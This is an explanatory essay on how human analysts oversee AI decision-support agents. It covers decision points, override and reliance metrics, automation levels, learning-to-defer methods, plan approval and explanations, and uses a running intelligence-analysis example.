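# Human control of AI decision-support agents: decision points, overrides and explanations for analysts

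## Decision-support agents, decision points, overrides and how reliance is measured

A decision-support agent is an AI system that carries out several steps of an analysis and then recommends a conclusion or an action to an analyst. The analyst is the expert who evaluates its output, for example an intelligence officer, a radiologist, a judge who sets bail or a caseworker who screens reports of child abuse. Older decision aids gave the analyst a single output to evaluate, such as a risk score. An agent searches, selects, reads and drafts before the analyst sees anything, and a mistake at any of those steps can end up in the recommendation.

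Intelligence and defence bodies have begun to plan for such systems. *CIA Moves to Embed AI Across Intelligence Workflows* reports that the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, has outlined a plan to put AI "co-workers" on all of the agency's analytic platforms, where they would help draft assessments while officers keep the final judgment. CSIAC's *Agentic AI Strategic Adoption in the DoD* (2025), a research summary for the US Department of Defense, describes agents that analyse data, make decisions and act with very little human intervention. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile unless someone decides where humans intervene.

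### One assessment from start to finish

Suppose a ministry asks an intelligence analyst whether a factory has started making engines for military drones. The work would roughly follow the traditional intelligence cycle, which The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* lists as collection, processing, analysis, production and dissemination.

| Step | What the agent may do | Where the analyst may step in |
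|---|---|---|
| Collect sources | Search customs records, satellite images and local news, and rank the results | Widen the search, add a source, strike out an unreliable one |
| Extract facts | Translate, and pull out names, dates and quantities | Check an extract against the original |
| Weigh hypotheses | Score "drone engines" against "tractor engines" | Change the weights, add a third hypothesis |
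| Draft | Write the assessment and attach a confidence level | Rewrite it, lower the confidence, send it back |
| Release | Send the assessment to the ministry | Approve, hold or refuse |

Each entry in the right-hand column is a possible decision point, a step where the agent stops, or a person can stop it, for a human judgement. An override is a human decision that rejects or changes what the agent recommended or was about to do. Examples include striking out a source at the first step and refusing release at the last.

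The placement of decision points matters because later steps build on earlier errors. If the agent mistranslates "spare parts" in a customs entry as "whole engines", an analyst who checks the extracts can correct it in a minute, but one who sees only the draft gets a fluent paragraph with a source attached and may not notice the error. Much of the human checking currently comes late. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence But Not the System Around It*, an analyst may receive machine-generated correlations in seconds and then wait hours or days for sourcing validation, coordination between agencies or product approval.

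*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026) describes a proposed design for the Brazilian armed forces in which a coordinating agent splits the user's request into subtasks and passes them to specialised agents, each with access to only part of the data and tools. The design has a fixed decision point, where a human must approve any recommendation that could affect operational or weapon systems. Every recommendation must also come with a justification that the user can trace to its sources. Because only some recommendations need approval, somebody has to decide beforehand which ones count as affecting operations, and an assessment of a factory, for example, might not.

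Other designs have no fixed approval step. In a mixed-initiative system, either the person or the machine may take the next step. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) gives the example of a tool that arranges the points of a network diagram by similarity. The user can drag a point elsewhere, and the tool incorporates the new position into its layout. The user overrides the tool by contributing to the shared layout, without approving or refusing anything. *A Design Space for Intelligent Agents in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics* (2025) classified 207 human and software agents in 90 such systems and found that the software agents generally had low autonomy.

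### In the loop, on the loop, or advice only

In a strict human-in-the-loop system, nothing the agent proposes takes effect until a person approves it. In a human-on-the-loop system, the agent acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. An advice-only agent cannot act, and the analyst makes the decision using its output as one input among others. Engineers also use levels-of-automation scales, which divide the range from full manual control to full autonomy into finer steps.

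The difference matters in practice when the analyst is distracted and does nothing. The drone-engine assessment then stays in a queue if it needs the analyst's approval, but goes to the ministry if the analyst is only on the loop.

Actual usage is looser than these definitions, which causes problems when people cite research. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, use "human-in-the-loop" for a decision-maker who may override an AI recommendation, which includes cases where the AI only gives advice. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the phrase to three traditions: aviation, where the human prevents harm; autonomous weapons, where the human authorises the action; and machine learning, where the human supplies feedback for training. Users of present-day agents inherit all three jobs. The EU's AI Act,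 as they summarise it, expects the overseers of high-risk systems to be able to interpret, reverse, override and disregard outputs, and to stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on them.

Most of the laboratory evidence is about people who receive advice but make the decision themselves. It applies only by analogy to agents that need a person's approval to act, because approving the fortieth step of a running task differs from answering one question with a suggestion on the screen.

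### Advice right or wrong, followed or rejected

For a single piece of advice there are four possible outcomes.

| | Analyst follows the advice | Analyst rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Correct override |

Over-reliance is the share of wrong advice that the analyst follows. Under-reliance is the share of correct advice that the analyst rejects. These measures have different denominators, so a single figure for "agreement with the AI" mixes them. The catch rate is the share of the system's wrong outputs or harmful actions that the reviewer stops, so for simple advice the catch rate and over-reliance add up to 100%. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants followed roughly six in ten wrong recommendations. They overrode 40.0% of wrong advice when it came without an explanation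 and 37.7% when it came with one, a difference well within chance.

Organisations that want to show that human control is real often have a simpler measure available, the override rate, but it carries very little information by itself. Suppose an AI gets 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases right and an analyst overrides 100 of its answers. Each override corrects the answer if the AI was wrong and spoils it if the AI was right. If 60 of the overrides fall on the AI's errors, the analyst corrects 60 answers and spoils 40, so the final score is 900 + 60 − 40 = 920. If only 10 fall on errors, the score is 900 + 10 − 90 = 820.

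| | 60 overrides hit errors | 10 overrides hit errors |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Catch rate | 60% | 10% |
| Over-reliance | 40% | 90% |
| Under-reliance | 4.4% | 10% |
| Final accuracy | 92% | 82% |
| AI alone | 90% | 90% |

The second analyst does exactly as well as a lottery. One answer in ten is wrong, so 100 overrides at random would hit about 10 errors. Schoeffer and colleagues give the general formula. If *p* is the AI's accuracy and *A* the share of its advice that the human follows, a human who cannot tell right advice from wrong should expect

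final accuracy = *A* × *p* + (1 − *A*) × (1 − *p*),

which here is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. With the same 100 overrides the outcome could lie anywhere from 80%, if every override spoiled a right answer, to 100%, if every one hit an error.

It follows that an analyst improves on the AI only if more than half of the overrides fall on errors. An analyst who overrides more than 200 of the 1,000 cases cannot improve on it, because there are only 100 errors to find and more than 100 of the overrides would fall on correct answers. At least on this simple scoring, useful overriding gets harder as the AI becomes more accurate. With an AI that is right 99% of the time, the limit on overrides drops to 20 in 1,000, and errors must be fifty times as common among the overridden cases as among all cases for the analyst to break even.

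Complementarity means that a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. The first analyst raised the score from 90% to 92%, but this does not establish complementarity, because if the same analyst would have scored 94% unaided, the AI made the result worse. Schoeffer and colleagues use the word in a weaker sense, for any result better than the AI's alone, so readers need to check which comparison a claim of complementarity is based on.

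The example also treats all errors as equal. Rogha (2023), in *Explain to Decide*, describes screening child-abuse referrals, where an unwarranted investigation can traumatise a family and a missed case can end in a child's death. An analyst there might reasonably accept lower accuracy to miss fewer cases. The arithmetic also does not fully apply to tasks with many possible answers, because rejecting a wrong answer does not guarantee finding the right one.

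### Did the analyst rely on the system at all?

An analyst who follows correct advice may have already known the answer. Many experiments therefore ask for an answer first, then show the AI's advice and ask for a final decision. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) sets out the usual measures. The agreement fraction is the share of all final decisions that match the system's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switched to the system's answer. The switch fraction is closer to what most people mean by reliance, but neither measure depends on whether the advice was good.

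The analyst's first answer, the AI's advice and the analyst's final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Researchers disagree on how to label them, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) compares the labels. If the analyst starts out wrong, gets wrong advice and stays wrong, the traditional scheme counts the case as over-reliance. A scheme that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023 excludes it because the advice changed nothing. Their scheme uses two ratios. The first is how often people switched when they began wrong and the AI was right. The second is how often they kept their answer when they began right and the AI was wrong. An analyst who switches in 40 of 50 cases of the first kind and keeps their answer in 5 of 20 of the second scores 80% and 25%, which suggests that they tend to defer to the AI.

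Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to judging reliance by how each case turned out, and point to a contradiction. Human-AI teams often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people follow it too little, but when researchers sort the errors, most of the loss comes from people accepting wrong advice, which suggests that they follow it too much. Guo, Wu and colleagues instead define the reliance level as the probability that a person goes with the AI when the two disagree, and compare it with the level that an ideally rational decision-maker would choose on the same information. Reliance loss is what the person loses by following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss is what they lose by following it in the wrong cases. The two analysts above override equally often. If they also began with the same disagreements,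 telling either of them to "trust the AI less" would not address the difference between them, which is in the cases they choose to override.

Asking people for a first answer has drawbacks. It is a form of cognitive forcing, an interface rule that makes people think before they see or accept the AI's answer. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used some version of it, so most of this research measures people who have already done some thinking. Schoeffer and colleagues note that many real decisions include no independent first judgement, and that people may cling to their first guess. The participants in 20 of the 22 studies were also lay people or crowd workers, so how trained analysts behave is still largely unknown.

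All of these measures work less well for agents built on language models. An analyst may keep the agent's framing, delete one of its claims and rewrite the conclusion after six rounds of questions. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue that accept-or-reject scoring fails for such work because there is no single moment of decision and often no agreed right answer. They propose measuring how much the final text differs from the system's draft, and planting known errors to see who checks. Planting errors comes closest to measuring the share of errors an analyst catches across a whole report.

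### Trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is what the person does. Beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and circumstances limit which intentions people act on. An operator who trusts a system may have no time to engage it, and an analyst with 300 alerts to clear before noon may follow a system they distrust.

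Questionnaires about trust are a weak substitute for watching what people do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between participants' stated willingness to rely on an AI and how often they followed its advice was r = 0.425, so stated willingness accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

People can rely on automation too much or too little. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to step in after the automated navigation malfunctioned; the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. The cause of overreliance is usually called automation bias, the tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence. One cause of underreliance is algorithm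 aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when one knows it is better than the alternative.

In *Automation*, a report to NASA on early automation-bias experiments, Skitka distinguished two errors the bias can produce. In an error of commission, a person follows an automated directive without checking it, or despite contrary evidence. The drone-engine analyst makes this error by signing a draft that a customs record on the same screen contradicts. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the aid failed to flag it. This happens when the agent's search misses the report that the factory's only customer makes tractors, and the analyst does not search further. The two-by-two table does not capture such omissions, because a missing document gives the analyst nothing to reject. An agent that collects its own sources creates more opportunities for them than a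 risk score does.

### Three views of human control

Some hold that experts can keep control by intervening at well-chosen decision points, as at the Brazilian approval gate. Others hope explanations will let analysts judge when to trust a system. The US defence research agency DARPA, whose definition Rogha quotes, wants AI that can give its rationale, describe its strengths and weaknesses and convey how it will behave in future. Mitchell and colleagues argue that a human in the loop often gives false assurance, because an overseer's presence does not make oversight reliable and long use of AI wears down the skills that oversight needs. A person can hold more than one of these views, and the Brazilian design combines the first two. The disagreements are largely about facts, such as whether explanations help people reject wrong advice or mainly make them agree more. *In Search of Verifiability*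 (2023) found that most experiments show no gain in appropriate reliance from explanations, though some show that they help. Other open questions are whether working professionals' overrides look more like those of the first analyst above or the second, and whether review stays effective through high volume and long stretches in which the system is right. It is also unsettled whether cognitive forcing or other forms of interaction can reduce over-reliance, and whether expertise and training protect analysts from it.

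## The case for expert control at chosen decision points

Designers who want experts to step in at chosen points assume that people and machines make different mistakes. Suppose an agent reaches the right conclusion in 90% of cases and an analyst working alone does so in 85%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are wrong in 1.5% of cases (0.10 × 0.15), so a system that always gave the case to whichever of them was right would be correct in 98.5%. If the analyst also gets wrong every case the agent gets wrong, the same system would be correct in 90% and the analyst would add nothing. No real system routes cases perfectly, but designers hope to gain part of the difference between 90% and 98.5%.

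Some gap seems likely. The analyst may have information that the agent lacks, such as a liaison report too sensitive to load into the agent's database, while the agent does not get tired after hundreds of customs records. Analysts also have limited time, so if an agency makes them review everything, they can spend very little time on each item. The designers' view is therefore partly an argument for keeping analysts out of most steps, so that they can focus on the steps where an expert is most likely to change the result.

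### A level of automation for each stage

The engineering version of this idea comes from research on underwater robots. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how a human operator and a computer could share control of a remote vehicle's sensors and mechanical arms. Their scale of automation has ten levels.

| Level | What the computer does |
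|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only when its own rules call for it |
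| 10 | Acts without involving the person at all |

An advice-only agent works at levels 2 to 4, and the Brazilian approval gate is at level 5. An agent that sends its assessment to the ministry at noon unless the analyst objects is at level 6.

A single level describes a whole system poorly, though, because an agent might search archives unsupervised and still need a signature before it releases anything. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides a task into four stages, each with its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. For the drone-engine question, an agency might set the search for sources at level 7, the weighing of hypotheses at level 4 and the release at level 5.

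Parasuraman and his colleagues wanted designers to choose these levels by considering first how each would affect the people involved, and then how reliable the automation is and how serious its mistakes would be. Their reason was that automation changes human work as well as replacing some of it. An analyst who no longer searches for sources must instead notice when the search has missed something.

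An agent's authority to act is also separate from its ability. According to *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance*, Riley proposed in 1989 to describe automation on two dimensions: how much relevant knowledge it has and how much jurisdiction it has to act. On that view, an agency can give a very capable agent almost no power to act without contradiction.

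Setting a level for each stage still treats all cases at that stage alike. An assessment based on six agreeing sources goes through the same gate as one based on a single blurred photograph. To treat them differently, the system has to decide in each case whether to involve the person.

### Act, ask or do nothing

In the 1990s, Microsoft's animated office assistant, Clippy, annoyed most users by offering help when they needed none. Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* set out twelve design principles for software that shares a task with its user, and a rule for deciding when the software should step in.

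Horvitz's example was LookOut, a program that read incoming email and helped schedule meetings. For each message, a classifier trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling, estimated the probability *p* that the user wanted to open the calendar or make an appointment. LookOut then either opened the calendar and filled in the appointment, asked whether the user wanted help, or did nothing.

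The choice depends on expected utility, the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. For acting, this is

*p* × (value of acting when the user wants help) + (1 − *p*) × (value of acting when the user does not).

The formulas for doing nothing and for asking have the same form, so each option is a straight line when plotted against *p*, and the best option at any point is the one with the highest line. Doing nothing is best when *p* is low, and acting is best when it is high. Asking tends to be best in between, because it is usually less irritating than an unwanted action but less convenient than a wanted one. This gives two thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking, and another between asking and acting.

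The thresholds depend on the user's circumstances. If the user is concentrating hard on something else, an unwanted calendar window does more harm, so LookOut should act only at a higher probability. If the user is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, and the threshold for acting drops. Users could also set the two thresholds themselves. In an agency, this would be a form of human control before any case arrives, and it would matter a good deal whether analysts or their managers set the thresholds.

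Two other features of LookOut would also work well in analysis. When the program could not work out which day a message meant, it showed the whole week and let the user choose. An agent that cannot tell drone engines from tractor engines could similarly report that the factory imports engine parts, without saying what they are for. LookOut also waited before interrupting, because Horvitz found that people spent longer on long messages before they accepted help. An analyst who is asked a question in the middle of another urgent case may answer carelessly. *A Design Space for Intelligent Agents in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics* suggests a more direct solution, in which people tell the software when they are available.

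### How good the reviewer has to be

Horvitz's rule needs a new definition of *p* before it applies to analysts. In LookOut, *p* was the probability that the user wanted help, but for an agent deciding whether to release a conclusion, it is the probability that the conclusion is right.

Suppose that releasing a right conclusion gains 1 and releasing a wrong one loses 9. Asking the analyst costs 0.1, and doing nothing is worth 0. Releasing without asking is then worth

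*p* − 9(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 9,

which is positive only when *p* is above 0.9.

Now suppose the analyst passes every right conclusion and stops a share *c* of the wrong ones, so that *c* is the catch rate. Asking is worth

*p* − 9(1 − *p*)(1 − *c*) − 0.1.

The middle term is the damage from wrong conclusions that the analyst fails to catch. For a perfect reviewer, *c* = 1, so the middle term is zero and asking is worth *p* − 0.1. Asking is then better than doing nothing once *p* exceeds 0.10 and better than immediate release until *p* reaches 0.989, so the agent should ask across nearly the whole range of *p*.

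If the reviewer catches half the errors, asking is worth 5.5*p* − 4.6 and is the best option only when *p* is between 0.836 and 0.978.

| Probability that the conclusion is right | Release without asking | Ask, analyst catches all errors | Ask, analyst catches half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | −1.00 | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 |

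The worrying case is the top row, where the agent is right 80% of the time. Such an agent is quite useful with a perfect reviewer. But if the reviewer catches only half of its errors, the agency would do better to ignore its conclusions, because the reviewer would approve enough bad ones to outweigh the good.

If the analyst catches 40% of errors, about the rate *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found for advice without an explanation, the range of *p* in which asking is best shrinks again, to between 0.859 and 0.972. If the analyst catches fewer than one in nine errors, asking is not the best option at any value of *p*. Mistaken rejections also narrow the range. If the analyst who catches half of the errors also rejects a tenth of the correct conclusions, asking is best only when *p* is between 0.852 and 0.957.

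So the argument for decision points depends heavily on *c*, and LookOut was an unusually easy case because its question, "do you want to schedule this?", was about the users' own wishes, so they knew the answer. When an agent asks an analyst "is this factory making drone engines?", the analyst may not know, and may have little to go on except the agent's own draft.

The calculation also assumes that the analyst catches the same share of errors in every kind of case. Experts are good at some cases and poor at others, and a better system would account for that.

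### Learning to defer

Machine-learning researchers study this as "learning to defer". They train a model either to answer a case itself or to pass it to a human expert, using data about where the model and the expert each tend to make mistakes.

An older method, rejection learning, lets a model decline to answer when it is unsure. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, explained that this is a poor guide to when a person should take over because it ignores how well that person would do. For example, a model that detects melanoma might do badly on a rare form without pigment, and rejection learning would send those cases to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at spotting that form, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer. For an illness the doctor knows very well, the model should hand over even when it is fairly confident.

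The difference between the methods lies in the training objective, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible. In rejection learning, the model pays for its errors on the cases it answers and pays a fixed penalty for each case it passes on. In learning to defer, the fixed penalty gives way to the expert's actual error on that case:

total loss = model's errors on the cases it keeps + expert's errors on the cases it passes on.

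Madras and colleagues proved that the two objectives are equivalent if the expert's loss is the same on every case, as it is when the expert is always right. A designer who routes cases by the model's uncertainty alone in effect assumes this.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, worked out the best possible routing rule when all errors count equally. The model should defer if

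probability that the expert is right ≥ probability of the model's most likely answer,

with both probabilities taken for the case at hand. Say the agent gives "drone engines" a probability of 0.7 and "tractor engines" 0.3. If an imagery specialist gets 80% of such cases right, the agent should pass the case on. If the only person on duty gets 60% right, the agent should keep it, although it is far from sure.

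Their training method adds "defer" to the list of possible answers, as if it were one more category. For each training case, the loss is

−log(share given to the right answer) − [1 if the expert was right, otherwise 0] × log(share given to "defer"),

where the shares are the model's outputs and add up to 1. If the expert got the case wrong, the second term drops out and training pushes the model only towards the right answer. If the expert got it right, training rewards the model for deferring as well. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the shares settle in proportion to the probabilities in the routing rule. In the factory example with the imagery specialist, "drone engines" would get 0.7/1.8 = 0.39, "tractor engines" 0.17 and "defer" 0.8/1.8 = 0.44. "Defer" is the largest, so the case goes to the specialist.

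This is also why the system needs data on the expert's errors. Computing the probability that a specialist is right about blurred photographs of factories requires past cases that record the material, the specialist's judgement and the true answer. The method uses only whether the expert was wrong, not which wrong answer they gave. Madras and colleagues thought that data pooled from many decision-makers might be enough, because people tend to share the same weaknesses. The true answer is harder to obtain in intelligence work. Analysts may find out whether a factory made drone engines only years later, or never, so a hospital that can follow up a biopsy is much better placed to train such a system.

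Training the model and the routing together also lets the model specialise. Mozannar and Sontag simulated a task with two groups of cases, in which the expert was good at one group and the model was too simple to handle both. Joint training let the model concentrate on the group that the expert handled badly. Over 200 simulated trials, the combined system was 6.39 percentage points more accurate than one that trained the two parts separately and compared their confidence (95% confidence interval 3.71 to 9.06). Such a model would presumably do poorly on the expert's cases if the expert were away.

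#### What the tests found

Madras and colleagues tested the method on two real datasets, one on reoffending by criminal defendants and one on patients' health. They could not easily get records of real decision-makers, so they trained a second model as a stand-in and gave it extra information. In one test they reversed 30% of the stand-in's judgements on younger defendants, which made it less accurate overall than the first model. The best deferring systems still beat both the stand-in and the ordinary model, which is complementarity in the strict sense, although no human took part. These systems did better by passing on more of the cases involving older defendants, whom the stand-in judged well.

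Mozannar and Sontag came closer to human data in a test on small photographs of animals and vehicles. Their simulated expert drew its answers at random from the labels that about fifty crowdworkers had chosen for each picture, and was right 95.2% of the time. The model and expert together were right 96.3% of the time. The model labeled 52% of the pictures itself, with 99.2% accuracy, and passed the rest to the expert. By these figures, the expert was right on only about 93% of the pictures it received. Those pictures were harder than average for people too, so the model's mistakes overlapped with the expert's.

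The gain also required more human work. A simpler system that compared separately estimated confidence scores reached 95.1% accuracy and passed only about 21% of the pictures to the expert, compared with 48% for the more accurate method. An agency would have to decide whether 1.2 points of accuracy justified more than twice the human work. The method can include a penalty for each use of the expert, much like the 0.1 in the calculation above, and a higher penalty makes the system defer less.

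Routing can also make a system less fair. In a test on detecting offensive tweets, Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated expert with equal accuracy on both groups. When they combined the two by comparing confidence scores, the gap rose to 0.449. An agency would therefore need to check the combined system's results as well as the reviewer's own record.

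*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes later work that extends the approach to several experts, which would suit an agency that has to choose between an imagery specialist and a customs specialist. A more basic limitation is that in learning to defer, the expert decides the case without a recommendation from the model, whereas most decision-support agents show the analyst a finished conclusion and ask for approval. A specialist who gets 80% of cases right unaided may do better or worse after reading a persuasive draft, so an agency can't assume that the specialist will catch 80% of the agent's errors.

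### Plans, gates and overrides in current agents

Agents built on language models take many steps, so developers must decide at which ones a person can intervene, a question that did not come up with photographs. They have mostly settled on having the agent show its plan before it starts and pause again before certain actions.

Magentic-UI, a research prototype that Mozannar helped develop and Microsoft released in 2025, has both. The user and the agent draft a plan together, and the user can edit it before anything runs. During the run, the user can interrupt or take control of the web browser, and the agent asks for approval before actions that are hard to undo. The developers tested it on general research questions, with a second language model acting as the user. When this simulated user had extra information about the task, accuracy rose from about 30% to about 52%, and the agent asked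 for help in only about one task in ten. A few well-placed questions can evidently help a lot if the user knows something the agent doesn't, though real users, unlike the simulated one, can get bored or distracted.

Three considerations usually decide where an agent should pause, and each has a counterpart in the worked calculation.

The loss from a mistake is smaller if the action can be reversed. If the agent files a document in the wrong folder, someone can move it back, and the loss might be 1 instead of 9. With a reviewer who catches half of the errors, asking is then best only for *p* between 0.40 and 0.80, and above that the agent should go ahead. If the action is irreversible and the loss from a mistake is 99, the range moves up to between 0.982 and 0.998. Below 0.982 the agent should not act even with that reviewer's approval. On these numbers, a mediocre reviewer makes a dangerous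 action acceptable only if the agent is already very reliable, although designers often treat a human signature as sufficient.

Scope is how far an action reaches and whether it goes beyond the task. Searching an agency's own customs database is part of answering the ministry's question. Sending the factory's name to a foreign intelligence service goes beyond that task, so the agent should stop before doing it, however high its confidence that the query would help. The Brazilian gate is a rule of this kind.

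Confidence is the agent's own estimate of *p*, and it is only useful if it is accurate. If an agent reports 0.99 on cases where it is right 90% of the time, it will release those conclusions without asking a reviewer, for an average value of 0. Asking even the reviewer who catches half of the errors would have been worth 0.35. Fixed gates for irreversible or far-reaching actions protect against the agent's overconfidence because they do not depend on its confidence.

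#### Reject, reassign or take over

When the agent stops, the analyst needs useful ways to override it. The simplest is to reject the step, for example by refusing to accept a customs entry as evidence. The analyst can also reassign a step, such as translating the entry, to another agent or to a colleague who reads the language. Or the analyst can translate the entry personally and then let the agent continue.

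Rejection is quick, but it can leave a gap in the work. The agent must also update any later steps that relied on what was rejected. If the analyst strikes out "whole engines" after the agent has scored its hypotheses, the agent must score them again, or the error will remain in the conclusion.

To take over from an agent at step 30, an analyst has to find out what it did in the first 29 steps. Operators of early undersea manipulators had a similar problem. They could take control by pulling on a stick, but by then the stick and the mechanical arm were often in different positions, and the operators had to align the two before they could work safely.

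Repairing an error is worth more than just stopping it. The worked calculation valued a stopped conclusion at 0. Suppose the analyst can instead correct every error they catch, with an extra 0.3 deducted for each correction. Asking now then beats doing nothing at every value of *p* if the reviewer is perfect. If the reviewer catches only half the errors, the lower limit falls only slightly, from 0.836 to 0.825, because missed errors still cause most of the losses. Better override tools are therefore worthwhile mainly for reviewers who are already good at finding mistakes.

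#### Does approving a plan help?

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested this kind of control in *Plan-Then-Execute*, a study of 248 people who used a language-model agent for everyday tasks. The six simulated tasks varied in risk and included booking flights and making credit card payments. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out. The researchers varied whether users took part in the planning, the execution, both or neither.

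The agents worked well when the plan was good and users took part where necessary during execution. But users easily misjudged how much to trust an agent whose plan only looked plausible. The evidence concerns agents that act under a person's control, but the participants were not analysts, and booking a flight is much easier to check than an intelligence assessment.

Plan approval might disappoint because the analyst approves the plan before the agent has gathered the evidence. For the factory question, "Search customs records, translate the entries, compare the hypotheses, draft" is a sensible plan whether or not the agent later mistranslates "spare parts". An analyst who reads the plan can notice that it leaves out satellite images, or that it includes a search the agency has no authority to make. Catching the mistranslation takes another decision point after the extraction.

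### A little control makes people readier to use an algorithm

The remaining argument for overrides is that experts get no benefit from a good system they refuse to use, and some power to change its output may persuade them to use it.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) tested whether people are more willing to use a model when they can adjust its forecasts. In the first experiment, participants forecast school students' scores on a standardised mathematics test and were paid for accuracy. They chose between using their own forecasts and a statistical model's, knowing that the model was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. About a third chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with about three quarters when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

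A second experiment varied the size of the permitted adjustment. Just under half of the participants chose the model when they could not change its forecasts. About 70% chose it when they could, and it made little difference whether the limit was 10, 5 or 2 percentiles. In a third experiment, people who could modify the forecasts were also more satisfied with the process and more inclined to think the model was better than they were.

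Participants who had some power to modify the model's forecasts also made more accurate forecasts, mainly because more of them used the model. This is good evidence that a little control reduces algorithm aversion, at least among people who receive forecasts and make the final decision themselves. An agency whose analysts are reluctant to use an accurate system could reasonably give them a little control over its output.

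However, people who use a model more readily don't necessarily use it better. An adjustment of 2 percentiles can barely correct a model that is typically off by 17.5. If people find that limit nearly as attractive as one of 10 percentiles, they seem to want some say in the outcome more than the ability to fix errors. The same concession would probably also make them readier to use a bad model. Someone whose own forecasts are off by 20 percentiles gains by switching to a model that is off by 17.5 but loses by switching to one that is off by 25, and the option to adjust looks the same in both cases.

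Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledged that people's adjustments often make an algorithm's forecasts worse, but argued that the gain from getting people to use the algorithm could outweigh this. That trade-off is reasonable when people rely too little on a good forecast. The argument gives little support to an approval gate, whose purpose is to stop the agent's errors. Overrides at such a gate have to correct those errors, and an analyst who feels in control while catching few of them may be less likely to ask for a better safeguard.

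## The case for explanations as a basis for trust

An analyst can stop an agent's errors only if something on the screen distinguishes them from correct conclusions. A bare answer such as "drone engines, 80%" looks the same whether the agent read the customs entry correctly or mistranslated it. People who see explanations as the basis for trust therefore want the agent to give reasons with every recommendation.

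Supporters of explanations argue that analysts need them because they are responsible for the assessments they sign. If a minister asks why a factory is suspect, the system's 80% confidence score is a poor answer. The analyst needs to understand the grounds for the judgement well enough to defend it, or to withdraw it if they are weak. Supporters also expect explanations to show when a system is facing a case it can't handle. Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* gives the example of a model that diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights a mark outside the lung. A doctor who saw only the diagnosis might accept it, but the highlighted mark is a good reason to doubt it.

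Rogha reports an argument by Doshi-Velez and Kim that people can do without explanations if a system's mistakes are harmless or long use has shown that it works, as with machines that sort letters by postcode. Explanations matter more when, as in intelligence analysis, nobody can test the system on every situation that might arise or write down in full what it should do.

### DARPA's programme

DARPA launched a research programme on explainable AI in 2016. According to *The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood, 2023), a monograph from the US National Intelligence University, the programme aimed to make models' recommendations easier to interpret and thereby increase trust between people and AI. The most powerful models had become so complex that even their designers could not always follow how they reached an answer. Hood points out that an organisation may therefore give up a better model for a simpler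 one that its staff can understand.

Military analysts were already using such models. In Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme, an algorithm searched video of Islamic State fighters in Iraq and Syria for certain objects, flagged what it found and sent it, with an assessment, to a person. *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations*, a 2019 paper, considered similar problems for allied forces, including the analysis of crowded urban terrain. It treated explainability as the basis for confidence and paired it with "tellability", roughly how easily a person can give the system new information.

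Hood also lists four principles from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A system should give evidence for its output, present it in a form its users understand, accurately reflect how it reached the output, and make recommendations only in situations it was designed for. A system can meet some of these principles and fail others. For example, a language model can write a clear explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

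### What analysts ask for

US intelligence analysts already have rules for explaining their own work. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) usually known as ICD 203, applies to every analytic product. It never mentions AI, but an analyst who signs an agent's draft still has to meet it. The analyst must describe how good the sources are, including whether someone may have planted them to deceive, keep information separate from assumptions and judgements, and assess plausible alternative explanations. Under ODNI's *ICD 208*, readers should be able to find and retrieve the sources themselves.

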